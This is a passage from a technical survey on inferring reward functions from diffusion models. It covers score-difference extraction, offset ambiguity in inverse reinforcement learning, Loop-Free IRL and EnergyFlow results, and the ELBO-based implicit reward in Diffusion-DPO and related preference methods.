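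At least some of the models should have a known beta, a fixed reference model and a memoryless noise schedule, and should train until they converge. In theory, beta times the recovered reward should then rise by one point for each point on the scorer, once any scale factor from fitting means instead of scores is removed. With an unknown beta or no penalty, only the ranking is worth comparing. In both cases, only images from the same prompt can be compared, because each prompt has its own unknown constant.

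Comparing every recovered reward with every scorer would also be useful, and the 13 models from Hamidieh and colleagues would allow it. The reward from the saturation model should match saturation better than it matches symmetry or contrast. Compressibility and incompressibility are exact opposites, so their recovered rewards should rank images in opposite orders, and checking this would expose a sign error. Some mix-ups would be understandable, because Hamidieh and colleagues found that on 1,000 photographs, sharpness, edge density, entropy and the two file-size scorers are correlated, while most of the others vary independently.

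If the recovered rewards failed this test, the three-Gaussian example from Lee and colleagues could help explain why, because its reward and both noised distributions are known exactly. Fitting a reward network to the exact score difference would show how much error the fitting step adds by itself. Researchers could then add the other sources of error one at a time, first by replacing the exact scores with trained networks, and then by replacing the exact tilted distribution with a fine-tuned model.

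## Rewards recovered from a diffusion policy and a simple reference

Nuti and colleagues never compared their recovered rewards with the true ones sample by sample. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did so on six simulated control tasks in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*. They trained only one diffusion model and used a distribution whose score has a simple formula instead of a base model.

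The trained model is a diffusion policy π(a|s), which generates an action a for a given state s. The diffusion process adds noise only to the action. The reference μ(a|s) describes how the demonstrator would act if every action were equally good. If the reference is a standard Gaussian, its score is −a. If it is uniform over a bounded range, its density is constant and its score is zero inside the range, so the difference between the two scores there is just the policy's score.

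This shortcut only works near zero noise, because noise blurs the edges of a uniform distribution. Suppose actions lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A demonstrator who picked actions uniformly at random would then have a score of about −8 at a = 1. Anyone who took the reference score to be zero would wrongly conclude that the demonstrator strongly preferred to avoid the limit.

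### Long-run value instead of immediate reward

A good policy takes the future into account, so its score reflects more than the immediate reward r(s, a). The soft Q-function measures the long-run value of an action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)]

V(s) = beta·log E_μ[exp(Q(s, a)/beta)]

Here s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. V(s) is the soft value of a state. It is the same kind of average as the soft value function of a noisy point, but it runs over the actions that the reference would choose. With a KL penalty for departing from μ, the optimal policy is

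π(a|s) = μ(a|s)·exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/beta)

This is the reward-tilted distribution with Q in place of the reward. Taking logarithms and then gradients with respect to the action removes V(s), which leaves

policy score − reference score = ∇_a Q(s, a)/beta

The slope of Q can be very different from the slope of the reward. Suppose a robot moves between a workshop, where it earns 1 per step, and a hallway, where it earns nothing. Its action a is the probability that it will be in the workshop at the next step, whichever room it is in now. Let γ = 0.9 and beta = 1, with a uniform reference. The immediate reward depends only on the room, so its gradient with respect to a is zero. But the current room doesn't affect where the robot can go next, so the workshop's soft value is 1 higher than the hallway's, and Q rises by 0.9 as a goes from 0 to 1. The optimal policy's score is therefore 0.9 in both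 rooms.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out that many inverse methods treat the log-probability of an action as its immediate reward. This amounts to assuming that the demonstrator ignores the future.

### The unknown offset for each state

Integrating the score over actions gives Q(s, a) = 0.9a + b(s), where b(s) is an unknown offset for each room. This offset plays the same role as the unknown constant for each prompt in a text-to-image model. The recovered function ranks actions correctly within a room, but comparing actions in different rooms requires the offsets.

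If we set both offsets to zero, choosing a = 1 in the hallway scores 0.9 and choosing a = 0 in the workshop scores 0. The true rewards, 0 and 1, have the opposite order. So do the true Q-values, which are higher for the workshop action by 0.1.

The loss doesn't depend on the offsets, so a neural network will not necessarily leave them at zero. If the hallway's offset is 2 higher, an agent trained with this function as its reward would receive 2 per step by staying in the hallway and only 0.9 by staying in the workshop. It would learn never to work, even though the function fits the demonstrator's score perfectly.

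Cao and colleagues prove that the ambiguity is exactly this large. For any function v(s), there is exactly one reward that makes the policy optimal and has v as its soft value function. With a uniform reference, and up to a constant, it is

r(s, a) = beta·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)]

With n states and k actions, there are n·k unknown rewards, but the policy gives only n·(k−1) independent numbers, so one unknown per state remains. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions, as in robotics.

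In the two-room example, let D be the assumed difference in value between the workshop and the hallway. The matching reward is D for being in the workshop plus 0.9·(1−D)·a for the action. This is the true reward when D = 1, but when D = 0 it rewards heading to the workshop and gives nothing for being there. Both rewards lead to the same policy, so we can't tell them apart from any number of demonstrations.

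The two rewards lead to different behavior if the environment changes. Suppose someone rewires the controls so that a becomes the probability of ending up in the hallway. An agent with the true reward would switch to low values of a, while an agent with the D = 0 reward would keep choosing high ones and end up in the hallway. Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant.

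If the environment stays the same, a safe choice is v = 0, which makes the reward beta times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference. This reward differs from the true reward only by the term γ·E[ψ(s′)] − ψ(s), where ψ is a function of the state. Adding such a term is called potential shaping, and it doesn't change which policy is optimal. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) introduced this log-ratio as a reward for improving a cloned policy.

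In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) used a learned reward to improve pi-0.5, a large robot model. The improved model matched or beat the original on all six simulated tasks and succeeded at least 90% of the time on five. However, they computed the reward from a small separate policy whose log-probability has a formula. A diffusion policy has no such formula, so its log-ratio has to be reconstructed from the score.

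### Loop-Free IRL, stage by stage

Chen and colleagues call their method Loop-Free IRL because it trains its networks one after another instead of alternating between a reward and a policy. The first network is a diffusion policy fitted to the demonstrations.

The next network estimates Q. At slightly noised expert actions, its action gradient, divided by beta, has to match the policy score minus the reference score. This is essentially the loss that Nuti and colleagues use, with a formula in place of the base model. Chen and colleagues add an anchoring term,

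max(0, ξ − [Q(s, a) − Q(s, ã)])

where a is an expert action and ã is a slightly perturbed copy. The term penalizes the network unless the expert action scores higher by at least the margin ξ. It compares only nearby actions, so a state can still have several good ones.

Anchoring conflicts with the theory behind the gradient matching, because a demonstrator who follows the optimal soft policy often picks actions that are slightly worse than their neighbours. The robot in the two-room example will sometimes choose a = 0.5 even though 0.6 is better by 0.09, and the anchoring term pushes their values toward the wrong order. Success also depended heavily on the margin. In the U-shaped maze, agents trained on the recovered reward succeeded 98% of the time with a margin of 1, 57% with 0.5 and 61% with 2.

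A value network then estimates V(s). Computing V directly would require an integral over all actions, so the method draws actions from the reference and minimizes the average of

exp(z) − z − 1, where z = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/beta

Setting the derivative with respect to V(s) to zero gives E[exp(z)] = 1, which is the definition of the soft value. Any offset in Q also appears in V, so it cancels in Q − V. The method now has the log-ratio reward, which would be enough to train an agent in the same environment.

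To get an immediate reward, Chen and colleagues train an offset network b(s). For each recorded transition, the implied reward is

Q(s, a) + b(s) − γ·[V(s′) + b(s′)]

The offset network minimizes the square of this quantity plus a small penalty on b². It also has to make Q zero in states where the task has ended, because no more reward can follow. This end condition provides real information about the offsets, but the minimization only favors small rewards. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) also use least squares to choose a reward in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, and they describe a similar choice as selecting one representative from all the compatible rewards.

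That representative can be far from the true reward. In the two-room example, minimizing the average squared reward over the demonstrator's own behaviour gives D ≈ 0.21. The selected reward assigns 0.21 to being in the workshop and up to 0.71 to heading there. With the rewired controls, an agent trained on it would still go to the hallway.

Finally, the method refits V to the corrected Q and trains a reward network to predict Q(s, a) − γ·V(s′), with extreme targets clipped. Training requires no simulator, but the value network needs data already collected with the reference policy. Total training time, including the diffusion policy, was 41% to 69% less than that of the fastest baseline on each task.

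### How closely the rewards matched

Chen and colleagues computed the recovered and true rewards on the same state-action samples. The tasks were three mazes, a robot arm operating kitchen objects, a block-pushing task called Push-T, and a robot hand turning a pen. The Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship between the two rewards is to a straight line, and the Spearman correlation measures how well their rankings agree. Neither depends on the reward's scale or on a constant added to it. The "best baseline" columns show the highest value among eight other methods.

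| Task | Pearson | Best baseline | Spearman | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Medium maze | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Large maze | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Push-T | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Pen | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| **Average** | **0.77** | **0.69** | **0.85** | **0.76** |

Loop-Free IRL led on five of the six tasks by each measure. AIRL, the adversarial method in the master's thesis mentioned earlier, averaged 0.66 and 0.74. The weakest baseline, an offline version of maximum-likelihood IRL, averaged 0.47 and 0.54. The paper's table gives no spread between runs, so leads of 0.01 or 0.02 may not reflect a real difference.

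These are the most direct measurements of a reward recovered from a diffusion model's score, and they are encouraging but far from perfect. A Pearson correlation of 0.77 means that a linear fit to the recovered reward explains about 59% of the variance in the true reward, compared with about 45% for the kitchen task. The recovered reward matched the ranking of the true rewards better than their sizes.

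A high correlation also did not guarantee a useful reward. The correlations in the U-shaped and large mazes were nearly the same, but agents trained on the recovered reward succeeded 98% of the time in the U-shaped maze and 31% in the large one. Large mazes are harder for any agent, so the reward may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, an agent searching for high reward can exploit errors that barely affect an average over samples.

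Removing the offset network made results worse across the tasks. In theory, removing it shouldn't change which policy is optimal. If Q and V are exact apart from a shared offset, and that offset is zero where the task ends, the reward Q(s, a) − γ·V(s′) differs from the true reward only by potential shaping. The offset network probably helps because the estimates are inexact, the end states need correct values, and some shaped rewards are easier to learn from than others.

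Most other changes that weakened the score signal also reduced performance. Multiplying the noise by 8 cut success in the U-shaped maze from 98% to 68%, which is consistent with the problem of reading scores away from zero noise. Performance also fell with a half or a quarter of the demonstrations. A flow-matching policy trained for the same number of epochs generally led to weaker rewards than the diffusion policy. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may need a different training budget or schedule, so this result doesn't show that flow matching is worse in principle.

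### EnergyFlow

EnergyFlow, the method of Ji and colleagues, uses a single network for both the policy and the reward. The network is an energy model like those described earlier, trained with the ordinary denoising loss on expert actions. With a uniform reference and a demonstrator who follows the optimal soft policy, the energy near zero noise is

E(a, s) = −Q(s, a)/beta + c(s)

where c(s) is again an unknown offset. The action with the lowest energy in a state is the one with the highest Q.

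Ji and colleagues also bound the effect of errors in the score. If the learned score is never off by more than η, the energy difference between two actions in the same state is off by at most η times the distance between them. They prove this by integrating the score error along the straight line from one action to the other. For example, with η = 0.5 and two actions 2 units apart, the error in their energy difference is at most 1.

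The bound requires η to hold along that whole line. A robot arm can go around a block on the left or the right, but the line between those two actions passes through actions that no expert took, where the score may be badly wrong. Ji and colleagues consider the assumption mild because networks with bounded weights are smooth, but smoothness only keeps the error from changing abruptly, so the error can still be large.

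To use the energy as a reward, they subtract a baseline for each state:

reward(s, a) = −E(a, s) + average of E(a′, s) over random actions a′

The random actions are 16 draws from a standard Gaussian. The offset c(s) appears in both terms and cancels.

They tested this reward on two tasks from RoboMimic, a benchmark for robot arms. In Square, the arm fits a nut onto a peg, and in Transport, two arms pass a hammer between them. They trained agents for 200,000 steps with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adds a bonus for varied behaviour. Agents trained on the raw energy stalled early. Agents trained on the centred energy nearly matched the success rate of those trained on an oracle, a detailed reward based on the true task. Adding the sparse signal for completing the task to the centred energy worked best.

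We would expect this stalling from the two-room example, since an agent can collect a stray offset by staying in the right state. Ji and colleagues instead explain it by saying that raw energy favours common states, whereas centring bases the reward on transitions between states. But their formula for the centred reward contains only the current state and action, and nothing in the training loss ties the offset to how common a state is.

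Centring replaces the arbitrary offset with a new one, because it subtracts an ordinary average, whereas potential shaping would require subtracting the soft value. Suppose that 90% of the random actions in some state have a Q of 0 and the other 10% lead over a cliff, with a Q of −100. At beta = 1, the ordinary average is −10, so every safe action earns a centred reward of 10. The log-ratio reward for the same action is only 0.11. If a network learned these centred values accurately, an agent trained on them could learn to linger at the cliff's edge, where avoiding a fall earns 10 points per step. This problem evidently did not arise in the two RoboMimic tasks.

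The energy must also be evaluated at some noise level. Ji and colleagues varied the read-out time on the Square task. The middle column below is derived from their noise schedule, with actions scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

| Read-out time | Standard deviation of the noise | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0100 | 94.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.0101 | 95.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.0107 | 88.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 78.4% |
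| 0.5 | 0.32 | 72.6% |

Success fell from 95.3% to 72.6% as the time rose from 0.001 to 0.5, which agrees with the theory that a reward should be read near zero noise. But noise can't easily explain the whole pattern. Success drops by 7 points between 0.001 and 0.01, where the noise barely changes, but by only 6 between 0.1 and 0.5, where the noise grows sixteenfold. The network takes the time as an input, so its output may change with the time for reasons other than noise, and some of the drop may be variation between runs.

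The best result equals the 95.3% that EnergyFlow achieved on Square by imitation alone, so the recovered reward was good enough to train a new agent to the level of the imitating policy. This is strong evidence that the reward is useful, but Ji and colleagues do not report its correlation with the true reward.

### If the demonstrator does not fit the model

Both methods assume that the demonstrator is soft-optimal, which means the odds of choosing one action over another depend exponentially on the difference in Q, with the same beta in every state. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that the recovered reward will rank all policies correctly if this assumption holds. They also show that a very mild departure from the assumed behaviour can cause a very large error in the reward.

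Human demonstrators are likely to depart from it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by the same researchers, cites evidence that people are often sensitive to risk and do not discount the future at a constant rate. RoboMimic's demonstrations come from people, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify what distribution produced the actions in their own robotic-manipulation datasets.

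Random error in how people carry out their actions is enough to distort the recovered reward. If a person always aims for the same action and misses by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, the score implies that an action 0.2 away from the target lowers Q/beta by 2. For a less steady person with a standard deviation of 0.2, the implied loss is only 0.5, so this person appears to care a quarter as much even though both want the same thing. If one person is steady in some states and shaky in others, the recovered reward will exaggerate how much the choice of action matters in the states where they are steady.

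Agents trained on such a reward may still do well, because aiming for the middle of the demonstrated actions is often good enough. But an auditor wants to know the preferences themselves, so a high success rate should count for less than a direct comparison with a known reward.

The choice of reference is an assumption too. Chen and colleagues tested it on three simulated robots with demonstrations from SAC experts, comparing a uniform reference with an untrained Gaussian policy. SAC's bonus for varied behaviour is equivalent to a uniform reference, so in theory the uniform one is the better choice here. It gave higher returns for two robots, but for Hopper the agent trained with the Gaussian reference earned 3,868, compared with 3,414 for the uniform one. A better return therefore doesn't prove that the reference was right. Demonstrations alone can't show which reference is right either,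 because a tendency in the reference and a preference in the reward can produce the same actions.

### One policy or two models

A learned base model helps with this last problem. If everyone moves a robot arm slowly because its motors are weak, a method with a uniform reference will infer a reward for slowness. A base model trained on ordinary behaviour would also move the arm slowly, so the slowness would cancel in the score difference.

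A simple reference has the advantage of an exact score. Only one network contributes errors, and no subtraction of two similar scores magnifies them.

Replacing the simple reference with a learned base policy would not remove the state-dependent offset, since both policies still generate only actions. The planners in Nuti and colleagues' maze tests add noise to states as well as actions, so their score difference also shows how the reward changes from one state to another. One constant remains unknown for the whole plan, or one for each starting state if the start is fixed.

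The published results don't show which approach recovers rewards more accurately. Chen and colleagues did not include two-model extraction among their baselines, and their maze results use different measures from the 2023 tests. The correlations they report suggest that fitting a scalar network to a score can recover much of a known reward. But Loop-Free IRL adds anchoring and offset calibration, so a fit without them might do worse.

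For image generators, a simple reference can't realistically replace the base model. If the reference were uniform over pixel values, the recovered reward would be the image's log-probability under the tuned model. That reward would mostly measure how typical the image is, and only a small part of it would reflect any preference added by fine-tuning.

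## The implicit reward in Diffusion-DPO and the bound it rests on

Developers often train image generators on pairs of images that people have compared, without building a reward network. The base and tuned models together still define a reward, which an auditor can compute without fitting a third network. This reward comes from how much more probable tuning has made an image, so it uses likelihoods, whereas the earlier methods used gradients.

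### The reward inside a preference loss

With the prompt c written out, the tilted distribution solved for the reward of an image x is

r(x, c) = beta·log[p_tuned(x | c) / p_base(x | c)] + beta·log Z(c)

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built a training method for language models, DPO, on this formula. Nobody can compute the prompt constant log Z(c), but it cancels when one image's reward is subtracted from another's for the same prompt. Preference data consist of exactly such comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference in reward into the probability that people prefer the winner x_w to the loser x_l:

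P(x_w preferred) = σ(r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Inserting the formula for r and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

−log σ(beta·log[p_tuned(x_w | c)/p_base(x_w | c)] − beta·log[p_tuned(x_l | c)/p_base(x_l | c)])

Training adjusts only the tuned model. The implicit reward is the quantity that the loss compares, beta times the log-likelihood ratio. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, subtracting a function of the prompt turns any reward into an implicit reward without changing the predicted preferences or the optimal model.

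The Bradley-Terry model also gives the reward a unit, because each extra point multiplies the odds of being preferred by about 2.7. Someone who knows beta could therefore read the implicit reward as log-odds. This works best if several people judged each pair and sometimes disagreed. If each pair has a single label, a model that can memorize the pairs can always lower the loss by widening the gap between the two images' rewards. The size of the gap then depends more on how long training ran than on how strongly people felt.

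### Why the likelihood is out of reach

A language model outputs the probability of each successive word, so the log-likelihood of a text is a simple sum. For a diffusion model, the probability of an image x_0 is an integral over every path of noisy images, from x_T down to x_1, that could end in it:

p(x_0 | c) = ∫ p(x_T)·p(x_{T−1} | x_T, c) ⋯ p(x_0 | x_1, c) dx_1 ⋯ dx_T

Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on compressed images of 16,384 numbers each. With 1,000 denoising steps, the integral has more than 16 million dimensions. Running the sampler many times doesn't help estimate the integral, because practically no run ends in the image of interest.

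Deterministic samplers have only one path to each image, and there is a formula for the image's likelihood. But Lai and colleagues point out that the formula involves the divergence of the learned field along the whole path, which takes a lot of compute to evaluate. Training would also have to differentiate through that path, and the gradients can vanish or explode.

Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO to avoid this problem. It replaces the likelihood ratio with a comparison of denoising errors, which any diffusion training program already computes. Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025) give the full derivation in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*.

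### From images to paths

The derivation starts by giving a reward R to each whole path. An image's reward is then the average of R over the paths by which the tuned model could have reached it. The penalty becomes the KL divergence between the two models' path distributions, and the same algebra as before gives

R(path) = beta·log[p_tuned(path) / p_base(path)] + beta·log Z(c)

This ratio is easy to compute for any given path. Both models draw x_T from the same noise distribution, so that factor cancels and leaves a product of T ratios, one per denoising step. Each step is a draw from a Gaussian around the mean that the network predicts. If both models use the same variance s² for the step, then

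log step ratio = (‖x_{t−1} − base mean‖² − ‖x_{t−1} − tuned mean‖²) / (2s²)

Suppose a step puts a coordinate at 1.0, the base model predicted 0.8, the tuned model predicted 0.9, and s = 0.5. The log ratio is (0.04 − 0.01)/0.5 = 0.06, so the step was about 6% more probable under the tuned model.

Splitting the ratio into steps is exact, but it needs a sampler that adds noise. For flow-matching models, *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from an equivalent noisy process, to which the same derivation applies.

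The price of working with paths is a slightly different reward. Averaged over the tuned model's paths to x_0, the log path ratio is

log[p_tuned(x_0)/p_base(x_0)] + KL(tuned paths to x_0 ‖ base paths to x_0)

The second term is also the difference between the path penalty and the intended one. It measures how much fine-tuning changed the denoising paths that lead to a given image, so an image can gain reward merely because the tuned model reaches it by a different path.

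### From the model's paths to added noise

Averaging over the tuned model's paths to a given image is still impractical, because the sampler starts from noise and cannot be made to end at a chosen image. Lai and colleagues add that the distribution of these paths changes with every weight update, which makes the training gradients noisy.

Diffusion-DPO replaces these paths with ones that are trivial to produce, by taking the image from the dataset and adding noise to it. Here the evidence lower bound comes in. For either model,

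log p(x_0 | c) = ELBO + KL(added-noise paths ‖ the model's own paths to x_0)

The KL term is the gap between the bound and the log-likelihood. Averaging the log path ratio over added-noise paths gives exactly the tuned model's ELBO minus the base model's, which equals

log[p_tuned(x_0)/p_base(x_0)] + base model's gap − tuned model's gap

Each ELBO is a lower bound on its own model's log-likelihood, but the difference between two ELBOs does not bound the difference between the log-likelihoods. Suppose that tuning raises an image's log-likelihood by 2, and that the base model's ELBO is 10 below its log-likelihood. If the tuned model's gap is 11, the ELBO difference is 1, and if it is 9, the difference is 3. The implicit reward is accurate only to the extent that the two gaps are equal, which has to be measured.

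Some developers skip the path argument. *LLaDA2.0* (2025), which describes a diffusion model for text, directly replaces each log-likelihood in the DPO loss with the ELBO.

Kim and colleagues object that noised copies of a finished image don't show how the model denoises. In one version of their remedy, they fine-tune one network on preferred images and another on rejected ones, then use the networks' predictions as targets in place of the added noise. They report better results than with the usual targets. The method still makes its noisy images by adding noise to finished ones.

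With added noise, the Gaussian steps reduce to denoising errors. Let ε be the noise added to x_0, and let ε_base and ε_tuned be the two networks' predictions of it at x_t. Then

ELBO difference = sum over t of w_t·E[‖ε − ε_base‖² − ‖ε − ε_tuned‖²]

w_t = b² / (2s²·(1−a)·(1−b))

where b is the variance of the noise that one noising step adds, as before. The tuned model's ELBO is higher for images that it denoises better than the base model does.

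### From the total to single noise levels

Computing this sum exactly would mean running both networks at every noise level for every image in a batch. Diffusion-DPO instead draws one level at random for each pair. The difficulty is that the sum sits inside the function −log σ, and inserting a random part of it there changes the average loss. Because −log σ is convex, Jensen's inequality says in which direction:

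−log σ(beta·T·average of Δ_t) ≤ average of [−log σ(beta·T·Δ_t)]

Δ_t is the winner's weighted improvement in denoising error at noise level t minus the loser's. Training minimizes the right-hand side, and sampling a single random level gives an unbiased estimate of it. The average over the added noise moves outside in the same way.

The two sides of the bound can be far apart. With beta = 1 and two levels whose margins Δ are 3 and −1, the total is 2 and the left side is 0.13. The right side is the average of −log σ(6) and −log σ(−2), which is 1.06. If both levels had a margin of 1, the total would still be 2, but the right side would be 0.13. For a given total, the loss is therefore lower when the margins are spread evenly over the noise levels, although the reward depends only on the total.

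An even spread is not possible because the ideal score difference vanishes at pure noise, so Δ_T is zero for every pair. A model trained on the right-hand side may therefore end up with a different reward from one trained on the left-hand side.

In *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024), the final loss is an upper bound, by Jensen's inequality, on a version of the starting loss that replaces the model's paths with added noise. The paper presents it as a bound on the starting loss itself, but the replacement is an approximation that could raise or lower the loss, so that bound isn't guaranteed.

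*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers also often replace the weights w_t with a constant. The true weights are far from constant. In the classic 1,000-step schedule, b rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. With the common choice s² = b, the weight is about 0.5 at the cleanest level and 0.005 at t = 300. With constant weights, the sum over levels is no longer the ELBO difference, and the cleanest levels count for much less than they should.

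### The per-level reward

What remains is a comparison of squared errors at one noise level:

r_t(x_0) = ‖ε − ε_base‖² − ‖ε − ε_tuned‖²

Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, interpret this as an implicit reward for each noise level. The training loss is

−log σ(m·[r_t(x_w) − r_t(x_l)])

where the multiplier m combines beta, T and the weight.

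Suppose the base model's error is 0.100 on the winner and 0.101 on the loser, and the tuned model's errors are 0.098 and 0.103. The winner's reward is 0.002, the loser's is −0.002, and the margin is 0.004. With m = 500, the preference probability is σ(2) = 0.88. Before training, the two networks are identical, so every margin is zero and every probability is 0.5.

The same margin could arise if the model's errors increased on both images. If the errors rose from 0.100 to 0.102 on the winner and from 0.101 to 0.107 on the loser, the rewards would be −0.002 and −0.006, and the loss would be the same. A negative implicit reward is therefore not evidence that people disliked an image.

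Li, Xu and colleagues show that the gradient of this loss is a weighted form of ordinary fine-tuning. It lowers the denoising error on the winner and raises it on the loser, with a weight proportional to σ(−m·margin), which is 0.12 in the example. They give 2,500 as a typical value of m with 1,000 noise levels. A margin of 0.004 would then mean a preference probability of 0.99995, so the pair would hardly affect training. Li, Xu and colleagues replace the sigmoid factor with a clipped straight line that never reaches zero, so training continues to widen margins that are already large. This may well improve the pictures, but it weakens the connection between the margin and the odds that people prefer one image.

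The value of m also depends on whether the code averages or sums errors over coordinates. Errors near 0.1 make sense as averages. If the code instead sums them over Stable Diffusion 1.5's 16,384 coordinates, the margin of 0.004 becomes about 66, and an m of 0.03 would give the same probability of 0.88. An auditor who wants the reward in the right units needs to know which one the developer used.

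Changing the prediction target also rescales the reward. *DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025), which tunes a music generator, compares errors in the predicted clean sample. This multiplies r_t by (1−a)/a, which is 0.01 at a = 0.99 and 3 at a = 0.25, so noisier levels gain influence. For flow matching, Li, Xu and colleagues compare errors in the predicted velocity, which divides r_t by (1−t)².

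### How it relates to the score difference

Let D be the tuned model's noise prediction minus the base model's. The score difference is −D/sqrt(1−a), so D carries the same information. The tuned model's error vector is ε − ε_base − D, and expanding its square gives

r_t(x_0) = 2·(ε − ε_base)·D − ‖D‖²

The first factor, ε − ε_base, is the part of the noise that the base model missed. The reward is positive if tuning moved the prediction towards it without overshooting too far. For example, if the base model missed by (0.3, 0.1) and D = (0.1, 0), the reward is 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05. If D = (−0.1, 0) instead, the reward is −0.06 − 0.01 = −0.07.

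If both networks are exact, the missed part averages to zero at every noisy point for images from the base model, so the mean reward is −‖D‖², averaged over those points. For images from the tuned model, the missed part averages to D, so the mean reward is +‖D‖², again averaged over the noisy points.

The earlier example with the linear reward r(x) = 3x and beta = 2 shows how the levels add up. Averaged over the added noise, the per-level reward is

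2a·(1−a)·(1.5x_0 − 1.125)

The bracket is the exact log-ratio of the two densities. With the ELBO weights and s² = b, the factor in front of it becomes the decrease in a over one noising step, and these decreases add up to almost exactly 1. Multiplying the total by beta gives 3x − 2.25, which is the true reward apart from a constant.

For the quadratic reward, which peaks at 2, no single level has to give the right answer:

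| Noise levels used | Peak of the average implicit reward |
|---|---|
| Near zero noise only | 1.33 |
| a = 0.5 only | 2.29 |
| a = 0.25 only | 4.27 |
| All levels, ELBO weights | 2.00 |
| All levels, constant weights, classic schedule | 2.24 |

This reverses the advice for reading the score difference, because the implicit reward at low noise is only one term of a sum. An auditor who evaluated r_t only at low noise would misplace the peak, even with perfect networks. Constant weights also shift the peak, but by much less.

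Covering every noise level helps because the noisier levels contain information about separate clusters that the score difference near zero noise lacks. The averaged reward is also a single number for each image, even if the score difference is not a gradient.

The implicit reward can still be wrong. Suppose tuning only adds the circular field that leaves a round Gaussian unchanged, so the true log-ratio is zero everywhere. The field contributes nothing on average to the first term of r_t, but −‖D‖² remains and becomes more negative with distance from the centre. The implicit reward would therefore fall towards the edges for reasons unrelated to preferences.

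Individual draws are also noisy. In the linear example at a = 0.5, the average per-level rewards of the images x_0 = 0 and x_0 = 1 differ by 0.75, which is also the standard deviation of a single draw. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the averaged reward, which approximates the log-ratio, from the single draws used in training. Lai and colleagues add the same noise to both images, which removes all the randomness from the comparison in this example and should remove some of it for real networks.

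Kang and colleagues measured how the size of the reward varies with the noise level, using 500 image pairs from the Pick-a-Pic preference dataset for each of ten noise ranges. The reward was smallest in the early denoising steps, where the images are mostly noise, as one would expect if the two models agree at pure noise. Kang and colleagues therefore sampled those steps more often and gave them more weight. The ELBO gives the most weight to the late steps, where little noise remains, so an auditor should not reuse the weights that a developer chose for training.

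They also let the reference model follow the tuned one, up to a limit on how far it may drift. Together, these changes raised Diffusion-DPO's average win rate over Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 69% to 79% on Pick-a-Pic test prompts, as judged by five automatic scorers. Linear-DPO uses a moving reference too. With a moving reference, the implicit reward relative to the original base model can still be computed, but it isn't the quantity that training fitted to the preferences.

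### Rewards for steps, single images and lists

D3PO, introduced in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023), treats every denoising step as an action and trains on paths that the model itself generated, so it needs no substitute for them. For each step i, its loss is −log σ of beta times the difference between the winner's and the loser's log step ratios. The paper equates beta times the log step ratio with the step's long-run value Q, but its formula leaves out the normalizing constant. With the constant included, beta times the log ratio equals Q − V, the amount by which the step changed the soft value. The missing V cancels in the loss at the first step, where both paths start from the same noise, but generally not at later steps, where the two noisy images differ.

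D3PO also assumes that every step on the way to the preferred image was better than the corresponding step on the other path, which need not be true. Suppose that both paths start at a soft value of 0.5, the preferred path goes to 0.4 and then 1, and the other goes to 0.6 and then 0. The other path had the better first step, but the loss trains the model to avoid it. Adding up the steps would avoid this problem, because in the ideal case the changes in soft value along a path sum to the image's reward minus the soft value of the starting noise. Despite D3PO's assumption, when Yang, Tao and colleagues generated preferences from known scorers such as file size, it raised the scores nearly as much as methods that used the scores directly.

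Diffusion-KTO, introduced in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024), needs only a like or dislike for each image. It takes the same step ratio as D3PO, subtracts a reference point estimated from unrelated images in the batch, and flips the sign for disliked images. It then maximizes an increasing function of the result. A sigmoid worked best, and it makes large gains and large losses count for less. Because there is no second image for the same prompt, the prompt constant no longer cancels. If the base model already makes good pictures for a prompt, log Z(c) is large, so a liked image may have a low log-ratio despite its high reward. The training signal therefore mixes how much people like an image with how far it exceeds what the base model usually produces for that prompt.

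Wang and colleagues' method, Diffusion LAIR, trains on a list of images that a reward model has scored. At the known optimum of its loss, each image's implicit reward is proportional to its softmax weight (its share of the exponentiated scores in the list) minus the average share. For three images with scores of 0, 1 and 2 and a temperature of 1, these differences are −0.24, −0.09 and 0.33. They preserve the order of the scores but not their even spacing, since the upper gap is 2.7 times the lower one. An image's target also depends on which other images are in its list. An auditor who recovered this implicit reward perfectly would therefore get the reward model's ranking within each list, but not the scale of its scores.

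## How accurate the bound-based implicit reward is

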